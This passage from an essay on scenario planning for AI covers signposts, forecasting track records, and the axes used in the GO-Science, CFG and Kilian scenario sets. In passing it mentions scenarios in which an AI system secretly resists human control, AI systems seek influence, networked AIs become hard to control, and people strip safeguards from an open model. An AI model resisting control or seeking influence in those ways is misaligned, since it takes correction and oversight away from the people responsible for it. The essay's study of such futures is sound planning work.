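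ChatGPT 3.5 is very old, and current models would write better stories. Persson and colleagues also point out that a model builds its futures from existing text and may therefore extend the past, which better writing wouldn't fix. This is a particular problem for scenarios about AI because a model's training data ends before its release. Without up-to-date documents, the model has the least information about the newest AI systems, and a seemingly daring scenario it generates may already have happened. Unum's habit of reading the sources itself is a sensible precaution.

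The ghost scenario has its own weakness, because interviews can only uncover assumptions that managers can put into words. Fazer's list contained the assumptions its managers all agreed on. If it had never occurred to anyone at an insurer that AI might do most office work, nobody would have put it on a card. Rowe and colleagues recommend a check that could help, in which members of the organisation and knowledgeable outsiders separately rate how important and how uncertain each driving force is. Where the outsiders' ratings are much higher, the organisation probably has a blind spot. The check takes a questionnaire rather than another workshop, so even a team in a hurry should include it.

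### Keeping the scenarios and watching for signs

An organisation can also keep its scenarios for longer and update its view of which ones matter. To do this, the team agrees in advance on signposts, observable events that would suggest one scenario is becoming more relevant. Looking for them is part of horizon scanning, the continuous search for early signs of change. Rowe and colleagues explain that scanners are overwhelmed by information if they have no scenarios to guide them, and that scenario work tends to be a one-off exercise without scanning.

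The US Defense Logistics Agency, for example, supplies the armed forces with everything except weapons. According to Schoemaker and Phadnis, 15 experts there rated the relevance of about 100 signals every quarter, cut them to the 20 or 30 most relevant, and debated those with managers. The agency noticed early that companies were slowing their use of radio tags for tracking goods, and it adjusted its logistics sooner. A quarterly meeting like this is much cheaper than a quarterly workshop. But few organisations commit to such a system and fewer pay to maintain it, according to *The case for Agile Scenario Planning* on the consultancy blog Serious Insights.

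Rowe and colleagues warn against simply taking signposts from ordinary intuitive logics scenarios. The early events in those scenarios may not be the ones that precede serious trouble for the organisation, so a team that watches only for them may feel better prepared than it is. They suggest that the team instead work backwards from the organisation's objectives. It imagines extremely good and bad results, then asks what could cause each one and what else could cause it. The earliest event in each causal chain becomes a signpost.

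A British university did this around 2017. One of its extreme results was a heavy financial loss. In one chain leading to that loss, deadlock over Brexit brings down the minority government, and Labour wins the election and abolishes tuition fees without fully replacing the money. The signposts were a worsening deadlock or a lost by-election, and the participants concluded that universities should start lobbying Labour at once. The deadlock worsened, and an early election followed in December 2019, but Labour lost it. So a signpost can correctly mark the start of a chain that later breaks. Lobbying was a sensible response partly because little would be lost if the chain broke.

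The same reasoning applies to the official's call-centre decision. Suppose she chose the more expensive contract, which the department can leave after two years with six months' notice. The bad result would be that the department keeps paying people to answer questions that software could answer just as well. Its earliest visible cause would be a system that can handle this department's callers. A new record on a public benchmark would be a poor signpost, because records fall constantly and most have nothing to do with benefit claims.

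She could instead have the best available system answer 500 past enquiries every quarter, and ask experienced staff to mark its answers and their colleagues' without knowing which are which. The signpost is reached when the system does at least as well as the staff on 60% of enquiries for two quarters in a row. She then calls a half-day meeting to mark the department's options against the scenarios again, and gives notice on the contract if it no longer gets a tick. She doesn't need a new workshop unless the system can do something that none of the scenarios allows for.

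The official should set the threshold at the level she expects systems to reach a year before the contract stops being worth its price, because ending the contract can take that long. If a system reaches 60% just after one test, the next test is three months away, the confirming test is three months after that, and the notice period lasts another six. At METR's recent rate, the task time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Call-centre work will probably change more slowly, but a threshold set at the point where the contract is already a mistake would still be of little use.

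Writing down the number in advance also makes the result harder to explain away. Schoemaker and Phadnis tell of a submarine captain who heard explosions from Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and assumed someone was blasting a new road. They add that the most valuable signals are sometimes those that fit none of the scenarios, because they suggest that the scenarios need revising. An AI system more capable than any of the scenarios allows would be such a signal.

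### Scenarios without a workshop

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) removes the workshop's storytelling without using a language model. An analyst writes a formal model that specifies the actors, what each wants, what each can do, and under what conditions. The analyst also sets a maximum number of events and chooses the drivers, whose final values distinguish one future from another. A program called a solver then searches for every combination of final values that a chain of permitted events can reach, and returns one story for each.

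The rules for an acceptable story are strict versions of what a facilitator would ask for. Each actor must have a reason for what it does, and events must connect with one another. The ending must differ from what the organisation expects and change something it cares about. In a simplified version of Shell's problem, the oil exporters can maintain an embargo only while they are united. The solver finds a story in which war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the exporters impose an embargo. It discards any story in which the exporters split and the embargo continues. As in intuitive logics, the stories have no probabilities.

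Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene on six countries, using a week of news reports to set their relations as of 1 January 2021. With at most five events, it produced eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs actually fought within five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs fought in that time.

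Picking five pairs at random would catch all three wars about once in 45 attempts. But nobody who followed the news in 2020 would have picked at random, and the researchers published their rules after the wars, so hindsight may have helped. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test. Some of the stories are also odd. In one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support, whereas in the real war Iran supplied drones to Russia. This might not matter for forecasting, but intuitive logics is supposed to help people understand how one event causes another.

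The second test covered four shipping routes. For the Suez Canal, the scenarios included the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023. They did not include the factory stoppages that followed in Europe, because it took more than five events to reach a stoppage. For Panama, the scenarios included a diversion, but the ships went around South America. In reality, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by train, and the model had no railway.

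Polyscene is fast. The six-country run took about eight seconds on a laptop, and each shipping route took less than a tenth of a second. A script can rebuild the starting position from the latest news, so an analyst could run the model every morning. Writing the model is the slow part. The researchers could use an existing classification of political events to define 65 kinds of action for the countries, but they had to assemble the 17 for shipping from the research literature.

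They did not test it on AI, where an omission like the missing railway would be a bigger problem. Fresh news updates each actor's position in the model, but when a new AI capability changes what the actors can do, a person has to notice and add the change. An analyst who had modelled GO-Science's slow world of 2023, in which AI systems respond when someone calls on them, would have had no reason to include actions that those systems could take on their own. Rerunning the model would then never have produced a story in which an AI system took such an action.

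## Can a workshop get the technical knowledge it needs?

A workshop needs people who know the technology in order to notice when AI systems gain a new ability, but it doesn't need them for every task. The table divides up the work for the official choosing a call-centre contract.

| Task | Knowledge it needs | A question the official's workshop would face |
|---|---|---|
| Set the ends of the capability axis | AI | What are the least and the most that AI systems might be able to do in 2030? |
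| Set the ends of the other axes | Law, economics, politics | How far might the public accept machines that decide on benefit claims? |
| Judge which outcomes can occur together | Depends on the pair | Could AI systems be very capable but hardly used? |
| Choose signposts | AI and the organisation | Which test would show that a system can handle these callers? |
| Work out the implications | The organisation | What happens to people who ring because they are in distress? |
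| Compare the options | The organisation | What would it cost to leave the contract early? |

Judging which outcomes can occur together is often not a technical task. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) described the future of AI with nine yes-or-no parameters, which gives 512 combinations. With one judgement, it discarded a quarter of these, the 128 in which the American and Chinese governments escalate their AI rivalry while AI agents cannot yet speed up AI research threefold. CFG reasoned that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without such gains. That is a claim about governments, which a historian of arms races can assess at least as well as a machine-learning researcher.

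The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but the office concedes that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could keep adoption low anyway. Someone who has tried to introduce new software in a hospital will understand those barriers better than most AI researchers.

A workshop needs AI specialists for only a few tasks, but those tasks come early and the rest of the work builds on them. The official can know everything about her callers and still choose the wrong contract if the workshop sets the low end of the capability axis too low.

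### Who has the knowledge?

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It recommends scenario analysis but criticizes it for giving no guidance on how to choose and combine driving forces. The results therefore depend largely on what the participants know.

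This is slightly unfair to intuitive logics, in which participants do chart each cluster of forces by importance and uncertainty. But the chart only records what they believe. If none of them has heard that AI systems can now work unsupervised for hours, they will put that force in the wrong place or leave it out.

Koessler and Schuett were advising companies that employ many of the world's AI specialists. A ministry or an insurer has to find its specialists elsewhere, and some of what those specialists would need to know is secret. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report on powerful models that the two companies have not released. Outsiders cannot try these models, and most cannot find out what the models do.

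METR got unusually good access when it assessed how much faster Anthropic's AI was improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a workshop can read METR's conclusion but can't check it against that evidence. Even with this access, METR's answer depended on whose models it counted. On one index of capability, it estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before when it counted only Anthropic's models, and 1.4 times as fast when it included other developers'.

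This secrecy seems to matter little to a scenario set. In Take-Off, GO-Science's fastest scenario, the AI systems available to the public in 2030 are about six months behind the best ones. If the gap were that large today, the best unreleased models would have a task time horizon about three times that of the public ones, at the recent growth rate METR reports. That difference is small compared with the distance between the two ends of a scenario axis for 2030.

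Lack of access to internal systems matters more at the low end, because a team of outsiders can check the low end only against released systems. These can lag behind internal ones, such as the Claude model that found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm in October 2026. The team could allow for this by assuming that today's best systems can already do what it expects public systems to do in six months. This assumption is crude, but overestimating current capabilities is safer than underestimating them.

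### Would more experts help?

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that inviting more of them to a workshop may not solve the problem. Katja Grace and colleagues ran a large survey in 2023 and warned readers not to treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, quotes their reasons. On many questions, the respondents disagreed so much that only a few could be close to right. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, so even the average was unreliable.

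The averages have also moved a long way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The researchers surveyed may have learned from the progress they saw. But people have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years in the future whenever they are asked, and 2047 was 24 years after the 2023 survey.

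AI researchers may lack practice in forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought them together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The 169 participants also included experts in other risky subjects, and the institute rewarded them all for persuading one another. After months of debate and millions of written words, the experts still thought it much more likely than the superforecasters did that AI would cause human extinction. Neither group found the other's arguments convincing.

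Nobody can settle that disagreement yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
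| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects like hydrogen and nuclear weapons. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits such formulas. Accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with any particular view of the long-term risks, so the results don't show which side was right about extinction.

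The institute has since set up a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, so luck may have played a part, but luck is a less convincing explanation now that experts have underestimated progress twice.

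In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest task time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter version of METR's usual measure. The longest horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters had by then come to expect slightly faster progress than the experts did. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030.

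Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and got a similar ranking. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies had expected progress to be a little faster than it was. Todd is a member of the panel and counts his own forecasts among the failures. He suggests adjusting the leaders' timelines, because what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

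This ranking needs some caution because very fast progress makes the most optimistic forecasters look accurate, and company leaders always have a commercial reason to be optimistic. If progress slows, the same people may rank last. The ranking also covers only forecasts of AI capability. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Replacing an economist with a computer scientist on a workshop's guest list will probably improve the discussion of how AI works, but there is no reason to think it will make the group's expectations more accurate.

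### If nobody can predict AI, are scenarios the answer?

Katzke argues for scenarios by pointing to the failures of experts and forecasters. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in similar cases, and for many questions about advanced AI there are no similar cases. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting website Metaculus, predictions only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. Another analysis, of different AI questions, found a better record but also found such questions unusually hard to predict. People who work on AI policy therefore cannot safely pick the most likely future and plan for it. Katzke concludes that they should test their strategies against several plausible futures and use forecasting as well.

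Someone still has to say which futures are plausible, and it's usually the same experts. Katzke points to a study by Kilian and colleagues, who described the future of AI with 14 parameters that allow more than 15 million combinations, then used a survey of experts to reduce these to four scenarios. He comments that the four are only as good at prediction as the experts' forecasts. He also accepts that a strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then decide which scenarios are more likely, a kind of judgement he had just called unreliable.

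A weaker form of his argument holds, because it is easier to give a range that contains the truth than to guess the truth. If a workshop in 2022 had drawn its axes wide enough to include any result the tournament's experts gave at least a 10% chance, three of the four results in the table would have fallen inside the range, and the Olympiad medal just outside. With the superforecasters' probabilities, only one of the four would have been inside. Four results are not many, but they suggest that experts who are poor at forecasting can still set a fairly good range, as long as the workshop keeps outcomes they consider unlikely.

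An ordinary workshop may drop a scenario that its members give a one-in-five chance, because the group has to agree that each scenario is plausible. Seeking agreement also moves the ends of a scenario axis towards the middle of opinion, which has been too low on AI capability for years.

A facilitator would do better to ask for the most extreme outcome that anybody in the room can defend. The person who proposes it should have to explain how it could happen, but shouldn't have to win a vote. On the programming problems, the median expert's forecast for 2030 was 33%, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. A workshop that wanted the high end of an axis should have listened to that quarter. Under this rule, somebody will occasionally defend nonsense, which may waste a quarter of the scenario set. That seems acceptable, since the group also keeps its more conventional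 stories.

### Guests and reviewers

The tradition of inviting "remarkable people" to workshops fits this well, because such guests only need to bring up something the group would otherwise have left out, even if they aren't right on average.

In mathematics, for example, a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median estimate was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

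A workshop that summer would have done well to invite both Marcus and Schmidt. Marcus would have supplied the low end of the range and Schmidt the high end, while a room full of typical AI researchers might have placed both ends decades too late. Nobody could have known in 2025 that Schmidt would be right about this, and plenty of bold predictions about AI have failed, but the group would not have had to believe him to write one scenario in which he was right.

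Famous guests are expensive and busy, so many teams ask outsiders to comment on a draft instead. Few organisations could assemble a group like the one that worked on the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios. The office held the workshops with government departments, and it names 16 outside experts who reviewed the work or gave advice. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The project team also had a member from the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government.

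The changes that GO-Science attributes to peer review, such as the separate axis for labour displacement, are sensible but modest. They may be modest because reviewers tend to improve the draft in front of them. By the time they see it, the team has decided which forces matter and grown attached to its stories.

CFG got more out of its outside experts by involving them for longer. It sent 20 of them a first draft in September 2024, held feedback sessions in November and took further comments until April 2025. In the draft, CFG had assumed that an arms race over AI would end in open conflict. Some of the feedback suggested that the countries might instead settle into a long, cautious rivalry, so CFG wrote both endings. But some key experts were too busy to take part, and CFG could add the latest events only in its final revisions, without another round of structured feedback.

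CFG also excluded anybody with a direct affiliation to industry, to keep the scenarios independent of commercial interests. This is reasonable, since a developer's employee may have a stake in how a government sees AI, but it keeps out the people who have seen unreleased models and, if Todd is right, the group whose recent forecasts were most accurate. Inviting former employees is a better compromise. One of CFG's experts, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Current employees can still help with the capability axis if they have no vote on how the government should respond, although they presumably can't reveal their employer's secrets.

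Whichever rule a team adopts, it will have few experts to choose from. GO-Science and CFG both list Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs in their acknowledgements. CFG also based its estimates of future computing power partly on projections from Epoch AI and from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Its 20 experts included an Epoch AI employee and two people who worked on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. These three were well placed to explain the projections but unlikely to find the mistakes in them.

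### Borrowing the capability axis

A team that cannot find good AI specialists can use work specialists have already done. Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies can often skip the first half of scenario analysis and examine existing scenarios for the risks they contain. They also allow for a separate workshop on those risks, which would let different people attend each half.

In an annex to its 2026 report, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) sets out three capability trajectories, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off, and invites departments to use them on their own. The Department of Health and Social Care went further and assumed high capability, reasoning that the health system has little influence over whether advanced AI will exist, but a great deal over how it uses AI and whether it becomes dependent on one supplier. The department kept the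 three GO-Science scenarios with advanced AI and reinterpreted the other axes for health and care. For example, it took access to mean whether hospitals have the infrastructure to run AI at scale. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about what each future would mean.

This seems a good use of everybody's time, because a hospital doctor, for example, can contribute little on the future of computing power but a lot on what happens to a ward when the software fails at night.

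The department achieved this simplicity by dropping both scenarios in which progress slows. As a result, its set cannot test what happens to a plan that depends on AI if the AI proves too unreliable for patients. Most forecasts have been too low, so it is safer to drop the slow scenarios than the fast ones. But a slow scenario would be the most important test of a plan to train fewer radiologists, for example, and the department could add one back with almost no effort.

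A workshop that borrows trajectories also takes on their makers' errors. CFG used a benchmark of AI research tasks to describe how fast each of its scenarios moves. For the end of 2025, its fastest scenario, Take-off, had a score of 1.21, which was also the median prediction on Metaculus. None of CFG's scenarios therefore allowed for the possibility that forecasters were too cautious again about that year.

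A workshop would therefore benefit from borrowing forecasts from somebody who publishes a track record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. They are grading their own work, but anybody can check the predictions because they are dated and numerical. A workshop could use *AI 2027* as the fast end of its axis and a version with a timeline a third longer as a middle case. GO-Science's trajectories are easier to read, but they describe only 2030, so a department will find it harder to tell early on whether the trajectories are too slow.

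AI may eventually supply some of these numbers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. They could give a team a quick second opinion on the ends of an axis. But Alexander lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. A workshop has to answer conditional questions to judge which outcomes fit together.

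The official with the call-centre contract can get most of the technical knowledge she needs by borrowing GO-Science's trajectories. In the slow trajectory, AI systems match a competent human assistant at well-scoped tasks but still need a person to step in occasionally. In the middle trajectory, they can do most of what a remote worker does. An AI company can't tell her whether an enquiry about a late benefit payment counts as well-scoped, but her own staff know how often such a call turns out to be about an eviction.

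She still needs an AI specialist for an afternoon to check whether existing systems have already overtaken the slow trajectory and whether her quarterly test of 500 past enquiries is fair. For example, if the department has published its answers to those enquiries, a system may have seen them in training and will look better than it is.

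## Can the scenarios differ in more than how capable AI becomes?

A department that borrows its capability axis from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) still needs a second axis. If it picks the number of jobs that AI replaces, both axes may measure the same thing, because more capable systems can replace more people. The gas company's managers could easily avoid such a pair, but it is harder with AI because capability seems to affect nearly everything else on the list.

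### What a correlation does to the four corners

Suppose a workshop crosses two axes, capability and adoption, and the participants think each is as likely to end up high as low. If the two are independent, each corner of the matrix has a probability of 25%, like the four results of tossing two coins.

But if capable AI tends to attract users, the axes are correlated. A correlation of 1 means they always land at the same end, −1 means they always land at opposite ends, and 0 means knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. For two evenly split axes with correlation *r*, each matching corner (both high or both low) has a probability of (1 + *r*)/4, and each mixed corner has (1 − *r*)/4.

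| Correlation | Each matching corner | Each mixed corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.8, two of the group's four scenarios cover futures with a combined chance of one in ten. The other two have to cover everything else, and they amount to "less AI" and "more AI".

Practitioners would reply that the method doesn't use probabilities. The Association of Research Libraries and the Coalition for Networked Information, two North American bodies that published a set of AI scenarios (ARL/CNI 2024), describe focusing on plausibility rather than probability as a core principle. CFG considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it. On this view, a corner with a 5% chance only needs a believable chain of events, and it may be the most instructive of the four because no participant was planning for it.

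The official with the call-centre contract shows why. She plans to give notice on it once an AI system passes her quarterly test. In a scenario with high capability and low adoption, the system passes easily, but a court rules that only a person may refuse a benefit claim. She gives notice as planned, and six months later she has nobody to answer the phones. Her test measured what AI can do, and she had assumed that she would be allowed to use it. If the workshop had skipped this scenario as too unlikely, she would have discovered that assumption only after the court ruled.

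So the mixed corners can be worth including, but their stories have to explain why the usual link between the axes broke, as the court ruling does here. If nobody can think of a reason, the corner is implausible as well as unlikely. The reply is weaker on the crowded corners, because a workshop that ignores probabilities can't notice that a single corner contains nearly half of what might happen and deserves more than one story.

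A facilitator can check for this before the group chooses its axes. Each participant privately estimates the chance of high adoption if capability turns out high, and the chance if it turns out low. If both ends of each axis are equally likely, the difference between the two estimates is the correlation, so 90% and 10% give 0.8. The check takes five minutes, and nobody has to assign a probability to a scenario. If most of the differences are large, the group should look for another axis or write several scenarios for each of the likelier quadrants.

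### What the GO-Science scores show

In the glossary of its 2026 report, GO-Science writes that axes should capture the most important uncertainties "but also be independent of each other". In an annex, it describes how the axes depend on each other. More capable systems are likely to be used more and to displace more workers. Higher capability also tends to go with arms races between countries and with lower security, because safety measures lag behind. Work on the first set had already ruled out 19 of its 32 combinations, which would have been unnecessary if its axes had been independent.

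The table uses GO-Science's scores from 1 to 5 to show how strongly capability correlates with each of the other axes across the five scenarios in each set.

| Axis | Correlation with capability, 2023 set | Correlation with capability, 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.22 | −0.64 |
| Security | −0.24 | −0.33 |
| Adoption | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Labour displacement | no score | 0.76 |
| Cooperation | −0.79 | −0.29 |

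These correlations are not evidence about AI, because GO-Science picked the five scenarios for their variety instead of sampling them. A single scenario can also change the correlations a lot. In the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use. Without it, the correlation between capability and use would have been 0.89 instead of 0.49. In the 2026 set, the correlation with cooperation would have been −0.82, much the same as before, if GO-Science had not added the hopeful Augmented Growth scenario.

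The scores show which futures the teams chose to write, which users of the scenarios need to know. None of the 2026 scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score below 4. GO-Science lost its only scenario in which people make little use of very capable AI when it merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, where adoption is 4. GO-Science also compares the speed of adoption in each scenario with that of older technologies, and the order from slowest to fastest is almost exactly the order of the capability scores. Adoption resembles the spread of electricity in Slow Burn, of the internet in Open Frontier and of smartphones in Augmented Growth, and is faster than that of any earlier technology in the other two.

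An official who assesses her options using only the five scenarios will therefore not test them against a future with very capable AI but low adoption, which GO-Science concedes could happen.

### Holding capability still

GO-Science found a partial remedy in 2026 by sorting its scenarios into the three capability trajectories and letting the other uncertainties vary within each. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the slow trajectory, while Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy share the middle one. The middle pair's passages on capability are almost word for word the same, as they should be if the two scenarios differ in something other than capability.

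That pair shows how much the remedy can achieve. In both scenarios AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, social expectations, the law and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most companies use AI to produce more rather than to employ far fewer people, unemployment stays stable and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, most companies automate many of the jobs that can be done remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and growth suffers because people spend less and much of the profit goes abroad. Labour displacement scores 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy. It is even lower in Augmented Growth than in Open Frontier, where AI is much less capable, so the scenarios vary a good deal despite the correlation of 0.76.

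However, readers can't tell which differences led to the outcome. The two stories in the middle pair differ on all five remaining axes, so a minister who prefers the boom doesn't learn whether to work on treaties, competition policy or employment law. The fastest trajectory, where capability is highest, has only one scenario, in which an AI system secretly resists human control during an arms race. A department that wants to know what else might happen if AI outperformed experts at nearly everything would have to write its own scenario.

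The Department of Health and Social Care went further and treated high capability as a baseline. According to the department's account, published by GO-Science, it redefined all the remaining axes except access. The security axis now covered whether rules can manage the risks without making the country less competitive, and the cooperation axis partly covered whether Britain builds or buys its AI. The department then examined each future from several perspectives, including patients' experience, the workforce and fairness. None of these is simply a measure of capability, and a hospital manager can say something useful about all of them.

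But the department didn't quite hold capability constant. The three scenarios it kept have capability scores of 3, 3 and 5, which range from matching an average person to outperforming nearly every expert. Their adoption scores are 4, 5 and 4, so they barely vary in how much people use AI, which is close to what the department most wanted to explore. The department's own versions may vary more, since it redefined adoption to include dependence on suppliers. Adding a scenario in which the AI is excellent but hospitals hardly use it would still have helped.

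Losing the scenario in which AI develops slowly is the more serious problem. An axis is meant for things an organisation can't control, so the department's lack of influence over whether advanced AI will exist is a poor reason to drop that axis. The gas company can't set the world price of gas, so it needs scenarios with both low and high prices. The department does, however, partly decide how much AI hospitals use.

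### Starting from more parameters

Another approach is to begin with many parameters and keep only those that don't determine one another. CFG says it began with 25, although its published lists contain 22. It kept nine that it judged to be as causally independent as possible. It removed some parameters as "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly through their influence on the nine. A global economic crisis, for example, matters because it could reduce AI developers' funding. It removed others as "downstream", or mostly consequences. These included job loss, defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment because of AI, and quick uptake, defined as more than a billion people using AI every week.

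CFG listed four rules for discarding some of the resulting 512 combinations, and two of them depend on whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. One is its rule against an escalating American and Chinese rivalry without such a speed-up. The other discards every slow world in which nobody knows how to make very capable AI share its developer's goals, because that problem matters less if AI stays weaker. (Taken literally, this leaves only slow worlds in which somebody has solved the problem, which can't be what CFG had in mind.)

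These two rules link the parameters again, even though CFG chose all nine to be independent. One parameter about capability now dominates the set. Rivalry and the control problem can combine in four ways. The rules allow all four if AI speeds up research that much, but only one if it doesn't. As a result, the speed-up appears in four-fifths of the combinations left after all four rules (168 of 210), up from half of the original 512.

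The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) grouped what was left into broader stories and published five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts these by whether capability grows fast or gradually and by only one other variable, whether one actor dominates the development of advanced AI or several compete. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, plot the scenarios on nearly the same axes, which they admit are not precisely defined.

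The other axis is a good one, though, because it is easy to imagine a single dominant developer whether progress is fast or slow. Some of the paired endings also differ in ways that have little to do with capability. In the scenario Big AI, a few companies control capable AI agents that still need human oversight. In one ending, the agents bring growth but leave human workers worse off, and in the other, the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.

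The endings of the Plateau scenario are less successful because they diverge over how capable AI becomes, which is odd in a scenario about a plateau. In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI stakes everything on one enormous training run. In the ending called A Bright Winter, the run brings only modest gains, investors pull out, and people slowly find good uses for cheap AI. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds and produces a more capable AI. A rival then publishes a similar model for anybody to download, and within months people have stripped out its safeguards and hackers are using it.

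CFG's filter also removes factors that some planners need most. Job loss may be only a consequence for a diplomat working on an AI treaty, but for the insurer Unum it is the driving force that matters most, and it would be strange to leave it out because something else causes it. Uptake looks like a by-product of capability if a team counts users, but much more independent if it counts the decisions that organisations let AI make. ChatGPT alone was most of the way to CFG's billion users six months after CFG finished its work, while most British businesses still don't use AI.

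*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses a still larger scheme, the one Katzke criticised. Each of its 14 dimensions has three or four possible values, such as a slow or a fast takeoff. The researchers received 79 survey responses on how likely each value was and 42 on how large its impact would be. They averaged the scores for each value, then for each pair of values. A clustering program grouped pairs with similar scores, and the researchers turned the four groups into scenarios.

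Things with similar scores don't necessarily happen together. The respondents gave three of the highest impact scores to a fast takeoff, an AI arms race and AI systems that seek influence. All three went into the same scenario, Emergence, along with centralised development and a timeline of less than 20 years. Low capability, national isolation and a timeline of more than 40 years went into Balancing Act, the scenario with the lowest impact. The procedure was meant to handle 14 dimensions, but it produced something close to a single scale from "less AI" to "more AI", as a carelessly made two-by-two matrix does.

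The Shadow Intelligent Networks scenario is the exception. No single AI system in it is very capable, but many modest ones communicate across networks and together become hard to control. A workshop that used only capability and adoption as its dimensions would probably not have produced this scenario, so the extra dimensions were of some use.

Kilian and colleagues also report correlations between the dimensions, including 0.94 between capability and technical risk and −0.7 between capability and governance. These correlations compare averaged survey scores, so they are not good evidence that capability drives everything else. The researchers told respondents to rate each value independently of the others, so nobody had to say whether more capable AI would make governance harder. The same analysis gives a correlation of 0.993 between when advanced AI arrives and what kind of organisation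 develops it, which is implausibly high for a political relationship and probably results from the averaging.

### Leaving capability off the axes

ARL/CNI took a simpler approach for research libraries, consulting more than 300 of their members and building an ordinary two-by-two matrix for 2035 with AI capability on neither axis. One axis is "societal intentionality", or how far people design AI with forethought and responsibility. The other is "societal adaptation", or how far society takes up AI and adjusts to it. These axes are attractive for a group with few AI specialists, because a librarian can debate either one without knowing how a language model works.

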